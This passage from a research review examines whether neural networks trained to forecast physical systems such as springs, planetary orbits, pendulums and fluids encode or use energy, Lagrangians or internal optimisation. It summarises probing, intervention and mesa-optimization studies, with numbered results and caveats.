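The results were much weaker when the spring had friction. The matrix exponential's encoding score fell to 0.54, no single method explained more than 16% of the variation in a hidden state, and all three together explained less than a quarter. The researchers suggest several possible reasons. The networks may have used a method not on the list. Damped springs also settle towards zero, so a network can predict their later positions without much precision. And friction gives a network more quantities to encode.

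Some networks trained only on springs that oscillate as they come to rest could also predict springs with so much friction that they come to rest without oscillating. The textbook formula for the first case contains sines and cosines, and the formula for the second contains only exponentials, but the equation of motion is the same. This suggests that the networks had learned something about the underlying dynamics, and probably not just the textbook formula for the oscillating case. The result doesn't rule out a search, because a search based on the shared equation would transfer equally well.

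*A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* studies even smaller, single-layer transformers and interprets them as state-space models that adapt to the data. A state-space model updates a summary of the past at each time step, so this interpretation is also closer to local stepping than to search.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Orbits are harder to predict than springs because gravity is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, whereas a spring's force is proportional to the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens (a transformer's units of input). Each system had up to ten planets, which were attracted by the star but not by one another. The network's predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.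 Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stayed where it was.

To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers developed an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way when the data allow several. The researchers fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it a little further, and examined how it generalised. Despite the name "probe", the method does not involve examining the network's activations.

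For example, suppose two recordings of different throws both end with the ball 3 metres up and rising at 5 m/s. The ball is then in the same state in both, so its future is the same. Researchers can fine-tune the network on a few labelled examples to predict some function of the state, such as the ball's energy. A network that extrapolates from the state will give the same answer for both recordings. If its answers often differ for such pairs, it is relying on something else in the recordings.

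For orbits, the probe measures how similarly the network treats two inputs x and x′:

similarity = −average of [m(x) − m(x′)]²

Here m is the network after fine-tuning on one small dataset, and the average is over many such datasets. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The labels in each dataset were a different linear function of the planet's state (the masses, relative position and relative velocity). They compared the network's similarities with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The two matched poorly, because the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

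They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions elsewhere were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. The correct formula is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star and r is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on neither the distance nor the star's mass. When the program received the oracle's predictions instead, it found the correct law every time.

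These formulas probably do not describe calculations inside the network. The program could combine only a few operations, including sines, cosines and exponentials, so it would return a formula built from them even if the predictions followed no simple law. The changes in the formula are more informative, because a network applying a single law would be expected to yield the same formula each time.

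The test was arguably unfair, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, and heavy and light planets follow nearly the same orbit around a much heavier star. A network trained on positions would not need to encode the planet's mass and would be unlikely to infer it. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled forces from every test orbit, so that only the distance remained to be accounted for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which affect each other's motion noticeably, but the formula was still wrong.

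### Whether fine-tuning erased the force

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge the test was meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network's weights unchanged and fitted linear probes to its activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates correlated with the true forces at 0.91. A linear probe on the raw input reached only 0.45, so the network's layers had made the force much easier to recover. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions correlated with the true values at only 0.05.

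Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Speed and distance from the star became harder to recover from those layers, but mass did not. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation is reasonable for the solar-system test, where all the planets orbit the Sun. It is less convincing for the test that produced the strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues drew those 9,000 systems from a distribution with many different stars.

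The evidence that the unchanged network encodes Newton's law is also limited. Internò and colleagues searched for formulas that fitted their probe's output, and the best of seven candidates contained a 1/r² term plus an extra expression made of sines. The simplest candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gives a force that grows with distance. Among the real planets, the probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its estimates for Uranus were off by about 70%.

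The two sets of results are compatible. A network's activations may contain enough information to estimate a force even if the network does not use that force to make forecasts or learn new tasks. Vafa and colleagues point out that many quantities may be recoverable from the same activations, and that ordinary probes can't show which ones the network uses. *The Objective Decides* (2026) likewise notes that successful decoding can reflect the probe rather than the model. This limitation applies equally when a probe decodes energy or a Lagrangian.

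Later experiments with similar networks give further reason to doubt that they learn a general law. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* describes transformers of about the same size that trained on systems with a single planet. When the experimenters added a second planet that had no effect on the first, the basic model's mean squared error for the first planet rose from 5.5 to about 197 square astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The error of a version that predicted changes in position relative to the star rose from 0.66 to 5.0, about the same as assuming that the planet never moved. Neither model had trained on systems with two planets, but the addition would not have affected a method that computed each planet's acceleration from its distance to the star.

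Some networks in the same study had the side task of predicting angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, adding this task reduced the average error in position from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU. Conservation may not explain the improvement, because a side task with a quantity that is not conserved did better in two of the five runs. The result therefore doesn't establish that ordinary training had failed to make full use of a conserved quantity.

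### Bins and noise

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu, who also worked on the spring study, and three co-authors offer another explanation for Vafa's result. They argue that the network lacked an accurate map of space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide, and given every bin its own token. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers that is random at the start of training, so the lists for neighbouring bins start out no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

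Vafa's trained network had only partly learned the coordinates. When Liu's team fitted linear probes to its token lists, they recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. A network cannot accurately calculate a force that depends on distance if its distances are this imprecise. The activations seem to have contained only an approximate force, which also fits the later finding of a correlation of 0.91 (an R² of about 0.83).

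The team studied the effect of bins in small transformers trained on sine waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Making the token lists longer than about eight numbers hardly helped. At larger scales, adding data helped less and less, so the most effective fix was to use fewer bins.

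The network can also take coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked worse. Liu's team traced the problem to errors accumulating when a network's predictions become its next inputs. Bins remove some small errors because each prediction is rounded to one of a fixed set of values. Without bins, the errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.

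The solution was to add random noise to the past positions during training, while still training the network to predict the correct next position. This teaches the network to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs, which it must do when it forecasts from its own output. Moderate noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on orbits with semi-major axes of 0.5 to 2 units, worked best. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers beat those that used bins at every dataset size.

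### Two positions or a hundred

Accurate coordinates were not enough to give the network a precise representation of force. What it represented best depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could use.

Newton's law needs only two. The simulated planets orbited a star of fixed strength, with positions recorded every 0.2 time units, and the leapfrog rule for such an orbit is

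next position = 2·(current position) − (previous position) − 0.04·r/|r|³

where r is the current position measured from the star. On a circular orbit of radius 1, the planet might move from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199). The rule then gives (0.921, 0.389), which is correct to three decimal places. This is the same kind of local stepping as in the ball example, with a force that varies from place to place.

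A network can instead use a long record to work out the shape of the whole orbit, then continue along it. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, so Liu's team call networks of this kind Keplerian and force-based ones Newtonian. The team looked inside the networks for the force, the lengths of the ellipse's two semi-axes, and a vector that points along its long axis and indicates how stretched it is.

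| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of force (R²) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Encoding of the ellipse (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Long-range forecasts | Less accurate | More accurate |

Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results, with the ellipse becoming clearer and the force less clear as the context grew.

Both networks could in principle have calculated both the ellipse and the force, so the difference between them probably doesn't come from how much information they had. Because the star's strength never changed, two positions are enough to determine the ellipse approximately, and the latest position alone determines the force. Context length seems to have affected which quantity was easy to recover from the network, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that the network used that quantity in its forecast.

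The result for short contexts also depends on the fixed star. In Vafa's data the stars had different masses, and two positions give a planet's velocity but not how strongly its star pulls on it. A network would need at least a third position to measure the acceleration, so one limited to two positions could not have made accurate forecasts, let alone learned Newton's law.

Long contexts help because small errors matter less when the network can compare many positions. For a planet on the circular orbit, an error of 0.01 in one of two positions can change the estimated speed by 0.05, or 5%. A speed 5% too high makes the predicted orbit take about 18% longer, so the forecast soon falls far behind the real planet. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions can average out most of this error. With a long context, training for accuracy favoured the ellipse, which made better use of the recorded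 positions, so such training doesn't necessarily favour the more fundamental law.

The team used only linear probes and did not intervene on either representation, so it is unclear whether the forecasts depended on the force or the ellipse.

### A whole orbit without an objective

The Keplerian network represents a whole path, which is part of what premise 3 predicts. But an action assigns a score to every path, and the properties of one ellipse, such as semi-axes of 1 and 0.87, don't rank it against any other. A network can therefore represent a system's motion globally without representing anything that could serve as an objective.

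Nor does using such a representation require a search. Take an ellipse with a semi-major axis a = 1 and eccentricity e = 0.5, which has the semi-axes just mentioned. If θ is the planet's angle from its closest point to the star, its distance is

r = a(1 − e²)/(1 + e·cos θ)

and over a short time Δt the angle grows by about hΔt/r², where h is the angular momentum per unit mass, here 0.87. At its farthest point the planet is 1.5 units from the star, so in 0.2 time units it turns by about 0.077 radians. Putting the new angle into the formula gives a new distance of 1.496. This calculation uses the shape of the entire orbit but never considers a different one. The experiments do not establish that the Keplerian network works this way, but they give no reason to think it does anything more elaborate.

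*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an imaginary calculating device that works in a similar way. The device stores a few parameters for the orbits of Earth and Mars, uses them to calculate where both planets are on a given date, and converts the result into Mars's direction in the sky. It has a compact model of both orbits, but it does not run a search to find them.

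Finding the ellipse might involve some optimisation, since fitting a curve to noisy points usually means minimising the errors. But the network would be searching over descriptions of the recorded past, guided by how well they fit the data, and not over possible future paths, guided by their action. Such a search would be just as useful for data that obeyed no variational principle.

The Keplerian network gives some support to the weaker version of premise 2, that prediction leads networks to encode conserved quantities. All the ellipse properties stay constant along an orbit, and when GM = 1 for the star, the semi-major axis a determines the planet's energy per unit mass, −1/(2a). A network that encodes the axis therefore contains the energy in another form, whether or not it uses that information as energy.

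These networks also complicate one test for whole-path search, which checks whether a computation returns to its original answer after a disturbance. Suppose an experimenter shifts one of the 100 recorded positions slightly off the orbit. A Keplerian network should fit almost the same ellipse to the other 99 and predict positions along it, especially if it trained with noise. A Newtonian network given the shifted position as one of its two inputs would predict a different orbit. The Keplerian network would have given little weight to one bad measurement, but someone who saw only the forecasts might think it was steering the planet back to its proper path. To distinguish this from a search, the experimenter would have to disturb a candidate path inside the network, not a position in its input.

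## Whether networks use the energy or Lagrangian they encode

Suppose two networks both predict the thrown ball's motion perfectly. When the ball is 3.2 metres up and rising at 6 m/s, the first network stores the height, the velocity and the energy, which is 50 joules, but calculates its forecast from the height and velocity alone. The second stores the height, the energy and whether the ball is rising or falling. It works out the speed from the energy, as √(2 × (50 − 32)) = 6 m/s, and then calculates its forecast. A probe would read 50 joules from both networks, but only the second uses that number in its forecast.

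An experimenter can distinguish the two networks by overwriting the 50 with 82. The first network still predicts a height of 3.75 metres a tenth of a second later, but the second now calculates a speed of 10 m/s and predicts 4.15 metres.

Premise 3 is about how a network uses a quantity such as the action, so the argument depends on networks that use the quantity as well as encode it. Probes found a force and an ellipse in transformers that predict orbits, but those transformers may or may not use them. Networks with a built-in energy function do use it, but only because their designers made them do so.

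### Reading a quantity and changing it

A probe can read something that the network ignores. It can also pick up something that merely correlates with the quantity, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The result also depends on the type of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tested one family of video models on a physics benchmark. Linear probes scored about 43–48%, while probes that could combine information across time scored above 93% on the same models. A powerful probe may do some of the computation itself. For example, any probe that can square and add can calculate the ball's energy from its height and velocity.

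*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier remedy from language research called amnesic probing, which deletes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the task depended on that information. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could recover the count from final-layer activations that had no effect on the answer. Replacing some middle-layer activations changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

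### Energy and the Lagrangian in a language model

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, looked for physical quantities inside Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights. They gave it the positions of three masses in a line, joined by two springs, at 32 to 512 successive moments. With no extra training for this task, the model had to predict the third mass's position at each of the next 32 moments, while the experimenters kept supplying the true positions of the other two. Its predictions improved as the history grew longer.

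Just before each prediction, the experimenters recorded the 5,120 numbers in the model's hidden state at eleven layers. They calculated how strongly each number correlated with various physical quantities and compared the 30 highest correlations at each layer. The Lagrangian had the strongest correlations. Its correlations were weak in the early layers, rose towards the middle, then levelled off or fell slightly. The peak was higher in larger versions of Qwen3, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Two other families of language models showed different patterns across their layers.

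Correlations with the Lagrangian were also higher when the forecast succeeded, while correlations with the third mass's position were higher when it failed. But in most failures the model got stuck on a nearly constant value, so the contrast may be specific to that kind of failure.

The model could not have known the exact Lagrangian, because the masses and spring constants varied between trajectories and were not in the prompt. It also could not have inferred the Lagrangian's scale from positions alone, because doubling all the masses and spring constants doubles the Lagrangian without changing the motion. The result for total energy needs particular caution. Energy stays constant along a trajectory, and the analysis used only 20 successful trajectories, so there were at most 20 distinct energy values. If 5,120 unrelated numbers also stayed constant along each trajectory, about 30 of them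 would correlate with those values at 0.6 or more by chance. Song and colleagues found much lower correlations with random values, but this comparison addresses the problem only if each trajectory was assigned a single random value.

To test whether the model used these activations, they calculated an attribution score for each one by multiplying its value by the rate at which the log-probability of the predicted digits changes with it. In successful forecasts, activations that correlated more strongly with energy-related quantities tended to have higher scores, especially in the middle layers. There was little or no such relationship in failed forecasts, or for correlations with the third mass's position or velocity.

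This is suggestive, but an attribution score measures a number's whole effect, whatever else the number encodes. For a ball rising at 5 to 10 m/s, velocity and kinetic energy correlate at 0.996, so a network that used only velocity would also seem to use kinetic energy. The near-zero results for the third mass make this particular confusion less likely, but the activations could still reflect some other combination of the three masses' motions. Song and colleagues chose attribution over intervention because it is unclear how to construct a direction that steers a model along a continuous physical quantity.

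### Overwriting a pendulum's energy

Liao and Cao, in *The Objective Decides*, did intervene. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its angle and angular velocity, then tested whether it used the pendulum's energy:

1. Fit a linear probe for energy. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations.
2. Run the network on one state, and on a second "donor" state with a different energy.
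3. Replace the first state's component along the energy direction with the donor's, leaving everything else alone.
4. Let the network finish its forecast, and record how the output changes.

If h and h′ are the activations for the two states and u is the energy direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activations are

h + u·(u·h′ − u·h)

They repeated this for many pairs of states and calculated the correlation between the change in output and the difference in energy. A correlation near 1 means the output follows the donor's energy, and a correlation near 0 means it does not.

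The probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00, but the correlation for the next-state forecast was −0.01. Liao and Cao then kept the network's activations fixed and trained a new output layer to predict the largest angle of the pendulum's swing, which depends only on its energy. For this output, the same intervention gave a correlation of 0.97. The table shows similar results for other systems.

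| System | Quantity | Probe (R²) | Correlation, next-state forecast | Correlation, new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Pendulum, transformer given past states | Energy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Particle attracted to a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Planetary orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
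| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The pattern also appears in Poseidon-B, a 158-million-weight model of fluids that other researchers had already trained, so it is not limited to small networks built for the experiment.

The likely explanation is that a network with the pendulum's angle and angular velocity doesn't need the energy, because those two already determine the next state. Interventions do affect forecasts when they change a quantity the forecast needs. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) studied transformers that predict simple systems described by one number, each governed by a parameter. Replacing one layer's attention output with the output for a different parameter moved the forecast towards the one for that parameter. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), pushing a video generator's activations along a probe's direction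 often made a ball roll right instead of left.

Liao and Cao conclude that a network's training objective determines whether it uses a conserved quantity. The new output layer is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the original forecaster never changed. A layer trained to predict an energy-dependent angle from activations in which energy is easy to read would probably use the energy. The 0.97 is most useful as a check that the method can detect such use.

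Two further results bear more directly on premise 2, because they concern whether the network forms the quantity at all. A network trained to predict the next state of a wave described by 32 numbers barely encoded energy in a linearly readable form (R² = 0.13), while one trained on the same wave with an energy-related target encoded it almost perfectly (0.99). When a pendulum predictor had to pass all its information through two numbers, it kept the state, and a linear probe found almost no trace of the energy (0.003). The energy could still be calculated from those two numbers, but the network had not calculated it. Pressure to be compact led this network to drop the energy, although premise 2 implies that the network would find this quantity.

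### The algebraic rule and its effect on the test

Liao and Cao propose that overwriting a conserved quantity in a network will change its next-state forecast if the quantity is a linear function of the outputs. For two carts of unit mass joined by a spring, the network outputs their next velocities, v₁ and v₂, and their total momentum is v₁ + v₂. The direction that encodes momentum overlaps with the directions that set the velocities, so changing the encoded momentum also changes the predicted velocities, even if the network makes no separate use of momentum. The correlation for momentum was about −0.7, though the paper also lists −1.02, which is impossible for a correlation. The carts' energy depends on the squares of the velocities, and its correlation was only −0.05.

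Changing what the network outputs can reverse the result. When the output was a compressed version of the total momentum, asinh(v₁ + v₂), the correlation became +0.60. There was a similar effect across the layers of Poseidon-B, where overwriting a linear quantity, the fluid's total velocity in one direction, had almost no effect in the middle of the network but gave a correlation of 0.36 near the output. Overwriting kinetic energy had almost no effect in either place.

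The rule also exposes a weakness in the test. According to the paper, the next-state result measures "how much the invariant already leaks into the output coordinates", so a network could depend heavily on energy and still produce a correlation near zero. A pendulum version of the second network from the start of this section would calculate the pendulum's speed from its energy. Raising the stored energy would make the predicted angular velocity more positive when the pendulum swings right and more negative when it swings left. These effects would cancel over equal numbers of swings in each direction. Liao and Cao compare the energy direction with random directions, but the comparisons they report numbers for use slopes, which can cancel in the same way. Measuring the size of the change regardless of its sign would settle whether cancellation affects the result.

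Another acknowledged limitation is that the test overwrites only one direction, so it can give a low score for a quantity the network needs. If a network stored three copies of the energy and used their median, overwriting one copy would change nothing. In pendulum networks that had to output an energy-dependent target, widening the hidden layer from 16 to 64 units reduced the test's correlation from 0.70 to 0.19, even though the probe's R² stayed at 0.98.

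Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) show the same problem in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, where they tried to change the direction of a ball's motion as encoded in a video model. The encoded direction was still more than 80 degrees from the target when they altered the activations along one probe direction, but came within half a degree when they used all the dozens of directions they had found.

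For the pendulum, Liao and Cao repeated the test with 5 and 16 directions at once and still found no effect, so hidden copies are a less likely explanation for that result. The Poseidon-B result is less certain because it is based on one direction among 768.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Song and colleagues suggest that a network uses its energy-related activations, and Liao and Cao suggest that it does not. Both results could be right because the methods differ. Attribution estimates the effect of slightly rescaling activations that may encode several kinds of information, while overwriting replaces one component and reruns the network. If Qwen's activations mix energy with the speeds of the masses, they could have high attribution scores even if overwriting the energy alone had no effect.

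The networks also had different information. The pendulum network received the complete state, whereas Qwen received only positions and had to infer how fast the masses were moving and how strongly the springs pulled. A summary of the motion, such as its energy, is more useful when a network has to infer these quantities. The energy determines how far a spring will swing, which might help the network correct for rounded positions. Liao and Cao's transformer also worked from a history and showed no effect of energy, but its task was easier because it received past states rather than positions alone.

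A language model also differs from a small predictor in what it has already learned. Qwen's training text presumably included physics textbooks, and the prompt described it as a physics simulator and named the spring system. Any Lagrangian in its activations might come from what people have written about springs. Even if Qwen does use the Lagrangian, its behaviour is poor evidence for Premise 2, which is about what a network learns from being trained to predict motion.

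Nobody seems to have applied the overwriting test to Qwen's spring forecasts, but there is some reason to expect a weak effect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent relations between broader and narrower concepts. In Qwen3-14B, probes often recovered these relations reasonably well, but changing the directions the probes found had little influence on the model's predictions.

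### Accurate forecasts whose energy drifts

If a network uses energy to keep its forecasts accurate, their energy should stay nearly constant. Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues tested this in a student project at Yale, *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026). They trained a diffusion model to generate the change in a system's state over a short step, then chained the steps into trajectories. Its mean squared errors were low, from 0.0003 for a pendulum to 0.006 for a spring, but energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much along the generated trajectories as along the true ones.

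Those ratios make the failure look worse than it is. True energy varies only through tiny numerical errors in the simulation, so dividing by its variation produces a huge number. For the pendulum, the generated energy had a standard deviation of 0.023 joules, about 0.2% of the range of energies in the data. This is still a real departure from conservation, and it arose within one-second trajectories. It occurred even though the model received a learned conserved quantity as an input and a correction after each step nudged the state back towards its starting energy, as estimated by another network. So a forecaster can be accurate over short periods without enforcing conservation, even when it has something close to the energy available.

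The project also trained networks to output any number that stays constant along a trajectory but differs between trajectories. For the pendulum and the spring, the output was almost uncorrelated with energy, with R² values below 0.001. The networks may still have succeeded, because every function of a conserved quantity is also conserved. If energies are spread evenly from 0 to 10 joules, for example, (E − 5)² is constant along every trajectory but has no correlation with E. Adding a weak comparison with the true energy at the start of each trajectory raised R² to at least 0.996. Each experiment used a single random seed, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but it is mathematically true that training a network to find any conserved quantity does not single out the Hamiltonian.

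### Sparse features in a model of fluids

Researchers have also looked for physical quantities without deciding in advance where to find them. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) studied Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights trained on simulations of fluids, plasmas and other continuous systems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a dictionary of 22,528. They compared each feature with enstrophy, a measure of the total rotation in a fluid, as layers of the fluid slid past one another and formed vortices.

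The feature that best tracked enstrophy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with it. But about 10% of all features passed the significance threshold, so correlation with enstrophy did little to identify the features that matter. The threshold was also lenient because it came from shuffling the enstrophy values in time, which destroys their gradual rise and fall, so any feature that changed smoothly had a good chance of passing. Some features initially marked similar regions in different simulations, but the resemblance faded as the flows developed. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found no stable match between features and familiar physical quantities.

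An earlier intervention on the same model, Walrus, had more success. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) subtracted the model's average activations on smooth flows from its average activations on flows with vortices. Adding this difference to the activations during a forecast created vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed them from a turbulent one. Similar differences made a fluid mix faster or a simulated system evolve faster. Adding the vortex difference also produced spirals in a simulated chemical reaction, where fluid vortices do not exist.

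These findings are compatible, since a model may contain a direction that produces vortices without keeping a running total of rotation. Fear and colleagues changed the last layer before the output is decoded, where a direction might alter how a flow looks without helping the model compute its motion. They leave open whether the steered flows are physically valid. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald examined a middle layer and did not intervene. Neither study looked for a Lagrangian, and the fluids lose energy to viscosity, so they test premise 2 less directly than a frictionless pendulum would.

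### What remains of premise 2

Premise 2 holds in a weak sense, because energy and related quantities can often be read from networks that predict motion. There is much less support for the proposed cause, that training for accuracy favours the variational description because it is compact. Energy is a function of the state, so a network that encodes the state well can make energy readable as a by-product. The wave predictor and the two-number pendulum network suggest that next-state predictors need not represent energy separately, and may not when their internal representation is small.

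There is also no good evidence that a next-state predictor uses energy or a Lagrangian when its designers have not built that quantity in. For a predictor that receives the full state, the best available test found no use of energy, although it could have missed some kinds of use. For a model that receives only positions, the question is open. If a network does not use the energy or Lagrangian it encodes, premise 3 does not apply to it.

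### The action of a whole path

Even a network that used the Lagrangian could do so without representing the action. When the ball is 3.2 metres up and rising at 6 m/s, its Lagrangian is 18 − 32 = −14 joules regardless of its path before or after, whereas the action depends on the entire flight.

No published study appears to have probed a next-state predictor for the action. The nearest work, *Action Learning for Scientific Simulations* (Liaw, Du and Du, 2026), trained networks to score complete trajectories by learning to tell observed ones from those generated by a simple random process. The score becomes an estimate of the stochastic action, which is lower for more probable paths. For a particle jostled between two resting places, minimising the learned action gave paths almost as good as those from the exact action. But the action was the training target, and a separate program searched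 for the paths. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn an action from examples, but it does not show that one emerges from next-state prediction.

A probe for the action would also have to look for the right thing. If the ball is at height y with velocity v, the action of its real flight over the next T seconds is

S = ½v²T − 10yT − 10vT² + (100/3)T³

At launch, with v = 10 and T = 2, this gives −33.3, as before. The formula uses only the current height and velocity and a chosen duration, so a probe that can square the velocity could recover this action from any network that stores the state, including one that only steps the state forward in time. Finding the action of a path the ball does not take, such as the −28 for the path peaking at 3 metres, would be better evidence of a search.

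## Optimisation and planning found inside trained predictors

Some trained predictors, including transformers that forecast simple dynamical systems, contain an optimisation process. That process need not be related to the action, so it matters which quantity it optimises.

### Fitting a rule to past states

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next state of simulated systems. In the simplest version, each state s was a list of numbers, and multiplying it by a matrix W gave the next state, apart from a little noise. W was a random orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect a list of numbers but never changes its length. A frictionless spring with unit frequency behaves this way if we record its position and velocity at equal intervals. The squared length, x² + v², is then twice the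 spring's energy.

Each training sequence had its own W, so memorising one matrix would not have helped. The network had to infer from the earlier states how each system moved. A standard method for this is least squares, which gives any candidate matrix Φ the score

L(Φ) = ½ Σ |sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ|²

The sum covers every pair of successive states so far, and a lower sum means Φ would have predicted them better. Gradient descent can then improve Φ round by round.

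A single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence, can carry out one round of this descent. The proof by von Oswald and colleagues uses a simplified, linear kind of attention. If the descent starts from Φ = 0 with step size η, the prediction after one round is

η Σ (sₖ · s) sₖ₊₁

where s is the current state. The layer measures how similar the current state is to each earlier one, then uses the similarities to weight the states that came next.

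Suppose we record the spring every quarter of a swing and get (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The current state, (−1, 0), has a similarity of −1 to the first state and 0 to the second. With η = 1, the prediction is −1 times the state that followed the first, so −1 × (0, −1) = (0, 1), which is correct.

After a full swing, one round of descent gives twice the correct prediction, because the record now covers each direction twice. A second proof shows how extra layers can correct this by gradually rescaling the current state. With enough layers, one round of descent on the rescaled state gives the least-squares answer.

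### How well the trained networks match

The proofs only show that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, the researchers compared trained networks with the hand-built algorithm.

For a single layer of linear attention, the match was nearly exact. The trained weights had the pattern in the proof, and the network's error equalled that of one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size and starting matrix. In a six-layer linear network, replacing the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 numbers lost almost no accuracy.

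Ordinary transformers are more complicated, but several results point the same way:

- The algorithm needs each state stored together with the one before it. Probes could recover the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's output.
- Probes for the next state, and for the rescaled current state, became more accurate from layer to layer.
- As the record grew longer, the errors of networks with three and seven attention layers fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the hand-built algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to resemble the networks.

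The seven-step comparison gave the same result for systems with hidden variables and for nonlinear systems. In the nonlinear systems, early layers transformed the states so that later layers could fit a linear rule to them.

The evidence is less direct for the deeper networks than for the single layer. Another method that approaches the least-squares answer at a similar rate could produce similar errors and probe results. Overwriting an intermediate estimate and checking whether later layers correct it would be a stronger test.

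### An objective about rules, not paths

The score L compares possible rules by their errors on states the network has already received. It does not compare possible future paths, and it has no kinetic or potential energy terms.

The same procedure would work on the cooling coffee, which has no ordinary action. If the coffee is 60, then 48, then 38.4 degrees warmer than the room, a rule that multiplies the difference by 0.8 scores zero, and one that multiplies it by 0.9 scores 29.5. The least-squares choice is 0.8, which gives a forecast difference of 30.7 degrees.

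In a further experiment, the researchers gave the trained networks lists of unrelated inputs, each followed by an output that a fixed matrix had produced from it. The networks' predictions improved with more examples, but remained worse than they could have been. The researchers traced the problem to the networks fitting every pair of neighbouring items, including each output and the unrelated input that followed it. A procedure that minimises next-state error over every successive pair would make the same mistake. Adding a specially tuned separator between examples reduced the error considerably.

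This result also shows how optimisation can coexist with local stepping. The spring networks that Kantamneni and colleagues studied had to obtain the four numbers of the stepping matrix from the recorded motion. They could have done this with an internal least-squares fit, then multiplied once by the matrix to get the forecast. Finding a learned optimiser in a physics predictor would therefore not be enough to support premise 3.

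### When training produces the optimiser

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, worked out when training leads to this algorithm. They analysed one layer of linear attention and systems in which W multiplies each number in the state by its own factor of size 1. They proved that training produces one round of gradient descent on the least-squares score if the network's weights begin in a particular diagonal pattern and the starting states meet a symmetry condition. Starting numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero meet this condition.

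Even then, the resulting optimiser can predict badly, because its step size η is the same for every sequence. For example, if the state is a single number whose sign flips at every step, the layer's prediction is the correct answer multiplied by η times the square of the starting value, because the layer averages over past pairs. If the starting values follow a standard normal distribution, the average error is lowest when η = 0.2. The layer then predicts −0.2 instead of −1 after the sequence 1, −1, 1, and −1.6 instead of −2 after 2, −2, 2. Zheng and colleagues proved that the learned optimiser cannot recover the next state for normally distributed starting states in general.

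The same paper also shows that when the starting states break the symmetry condition, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent. So even in this simple setting, whether a predictor contains a recognisable optimiser depends on details of the data unrelated to the law of motion.

### Shortest paths without a search

A shortest path through a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) resembles the path of a light ray under Fermat's principle, because both ends are fixed and the correct path minimises a total. If learning from extremal paths leads networks to search, a network trained on shortest paths should do so.

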